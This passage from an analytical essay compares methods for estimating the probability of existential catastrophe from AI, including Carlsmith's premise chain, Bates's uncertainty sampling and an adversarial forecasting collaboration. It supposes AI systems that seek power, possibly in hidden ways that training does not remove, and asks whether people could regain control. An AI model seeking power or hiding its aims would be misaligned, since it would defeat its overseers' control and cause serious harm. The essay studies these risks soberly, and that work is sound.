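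Bates's survey is more useful for finding where people disagree. The self-described experts put premise 5 at 76%, against 57% for the whole group, and this gap accounts for more than half of the difference between the two groups' products. The superforecasters also differ most from Carlsmith on premise 5. Forecasters seem to disagree more consistently about whether people can regain control of AI systems that have already done great damage than about how difficult alignment is.

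### When the inputs are uncertain

The probabilities given to the premises are rough estimates, and modest changes to them can change the total a lot. Carlsmith put low-end and high-end numbers into his chain and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. Six premises at 46% each multiply to about 1%, six at 61% to about 5%, and six at 86% to about 40%.

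Bates thinks this uncertainty changes the answer. He gives a headline risk of 1.6%, although the average answers to his survey multiply to 18.7%. His method, which comes from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, gives each premise a distribution of possible values instead of one number. A computer draws a value from each distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The results show how often the risk turns out low or high.

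Suppose an argument has three unrelated premises, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%.

| Premises at 90% | How often | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| All three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |

The risk is below 1% half the time, because a single premise with a low probability is enough to make the product small. Bates finds the same pattern in his model and concludes that the risk is more likely than not under 3%. He adds that a pessimist could instead conclude that if the risk isn't low, it's probably very high.

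This is right as far as it goes, but it doesn't lower the overall risk. The average of the four outcomes, weighted by how often they occur, is 12.5%, exactly what one gets by multiplying three premises at 50%. For any independent quantities $X_1, \dots, X_n$,

$$E[X_1 X_2 \cdots X_n] = E[X_1]\,E[X_2] \cdots E[X_n]$$

where $E$ stands for the average. If Bates's premises vary independently around his survey averages, the average risk is still 18.7%, and that's the figure to use for a bet or an insurance premium. His 1.6% tells you more about a typical draw. He thinks the average isn't much help in choosing a strategy, and that funders should spend more on finding out which kind of world we live in. That is sensible advice. But he also concludes that the AI risk community systematically overestimates the risk, which doesn't follow.

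The result also depends on the premises being unrelated. If a common cause sets all three at 90% or all three at 10%, with equal chance, the risk is either 72.9% or 0.1%, and the average rises to 36.5%. Carlsmith had noticed a version of this problem when he sampled from ranges himself. Sampling narrowed his range of totals, but he warned that it missed some of the correlations.

A commenter on Bates's essay objected that the method works best for Carlsmith's model, which is unusually conjunctive. If any one of the conditions in the three-premise example were enough for catastrophe, the risk would be above 90% in seven of the eight cases, and the average would be 87.5%. Uncertainty about the inputs makes low totals common when every condition is required and high totals common when any one is enough.

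Bates replied that Soares and others had made strong philosophical arguments for disjunctive risk but hadn't published a model he could test. He had looked for models with probabilities and found only Carlsmith's chain and ten reviews of it. The commenter agreed that Bates was right to use Carlsmith's chain, and guessed that people hadn't built alternatives because the scenarios overlap and are hard to separate.

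This was a fair reply to people who wanted a different number, but it doesn't make the chain's structure correct. Another commenter thought the essay's headline claims were too strong because Bates had tested only one structure. Cappelen and colleagues have since published a survival list with numbers, but it wouldn't settle the argument, because their list also assumes that a catastrophe happens only if every layer fails. A test would need probabilities for a list like Soares's and the chance of surviving when something on it is missing.

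### If the first two premises have come true

Carlsmith wrote his chain in 2021. A reader in 2026 may think that APS systems are already possible and affordable and that companies plainly have strong incentives to build them. This depends on how strictly one reads the definitions, especially of strategic awareness. Anyone who does take both premises as met, and leaves his other numbers alone, gets

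$$0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.099$$

or about 10%, twice the original figure. Some of the reviewers' totals change much more. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, gave premise 1 only a 10% chance, and without the first two premises his 2% becomes 21%. Nanda's 9% becomes 28%. Garfinkel's 0.4% rises only to 1.7%, so his optimism never depended mainly on AI taking a long time.

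Someone on the disjunctive side would say that the probabilities of the later premises should rise as well, because the risk is higher if the systems arrive early. Carlsmith's probabilities for those premises already assume that premises 1 and 2 are true, so their truth alone is no reason to raise the later ones, but his estimates cover every arrival date up to 2070. When he explained his 40% for premise 3, he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for. If the systems are already here, developers won't have had most of that time.

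An early arrival also leaves more years in which something can go wrong before 2070. Suppose, for illustration, that deployed systems have a 2% chance each year of doing a trillion dollars of damage. The chance of this happening at least once is 18% over the ten years from 2060 and 59% over the 44 years from 2026. Raising premises 3, 4 and 5 modestly, to 55%, 75% and 60%, would bring the total to about 24%.

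The early arrival of these systems counts against people who doubted it, but it doesn't show that people should trust the pessimists about the rest, because some of the most optimistic forecasters also thought it likely. Soares and Kokotajlo gave premise 1 high probabilities, but so did others with much lower final estimates. The anonymous engineer gave it 90% and had a final estimate of 2%, and the anonymous computer scientist gave it over 99% and had a final estimate below 0.001%. The superforecasters gave premise 1 80%.

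Keeping the later premises' probabilities unchanged would require good news that offsets the lost time. Such news might be evidence that training against visible power-seeking also removes the hidden kind, or that governments respond firmly to accidents that cause much less than a trillion dollars in damage. Developers may be able to find this evidence, because they can study existing systems far better than Carlsmith could study hypothetical ones in 2021.

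### What agreement can show

If a direct estimate, a premise chain and a survival list all give someone about 10%, their estimates are at least consistent. This rules out some mistakes, such as getting too low a product because they were reluctant to give a premise a high probability.

It's easy to produce that agreement artificially. The invented person with a direct estimate of 12% could raise premise 5 to about 76%, which brings the product to roughly 10%, or could cut the direct estimate to 5%. Either change makes the numbers fit, but we can't tell from the fit which one is closer to the truth. Carlsmith deliberately kept his own numbers consistent, and he doubts that rewriting his argument in several versions did much to remove his biases. Comparing the estimates also won't reveal a mistaken belief about the world that they all share. Someone who wrongly thinks AI systems will be easy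 to switch off, for example, will use that belief in all three.

Agreement between different people would mean more, but it's hard to get. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 22 forecasters, some worried about AI and some sceptical, to search for the questions behind their disagreement. Neither side changed its view much. The two groups were roughly 20 percentage points apart on the probability of existential catastrophe, and learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions they found would be expected to narrow that gap by about one point.

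The two groups were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within a thousand years AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. So a good part of their disagreement seems to be about how soon things would go wrong and how badly, which supports specifying the date and the outcome before comparing estimates.

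An experiment could test more cleanly how much the form of the argument matters by randomly assigning people from one large group to a premise chain, a survival list or a single direct question. Random assignment would spread optimists and pessimists roughly evenly across the three groups. If the groups' answers still differed as widely as Carlsmith's and Soares's, the form of the question would have to be the cause.
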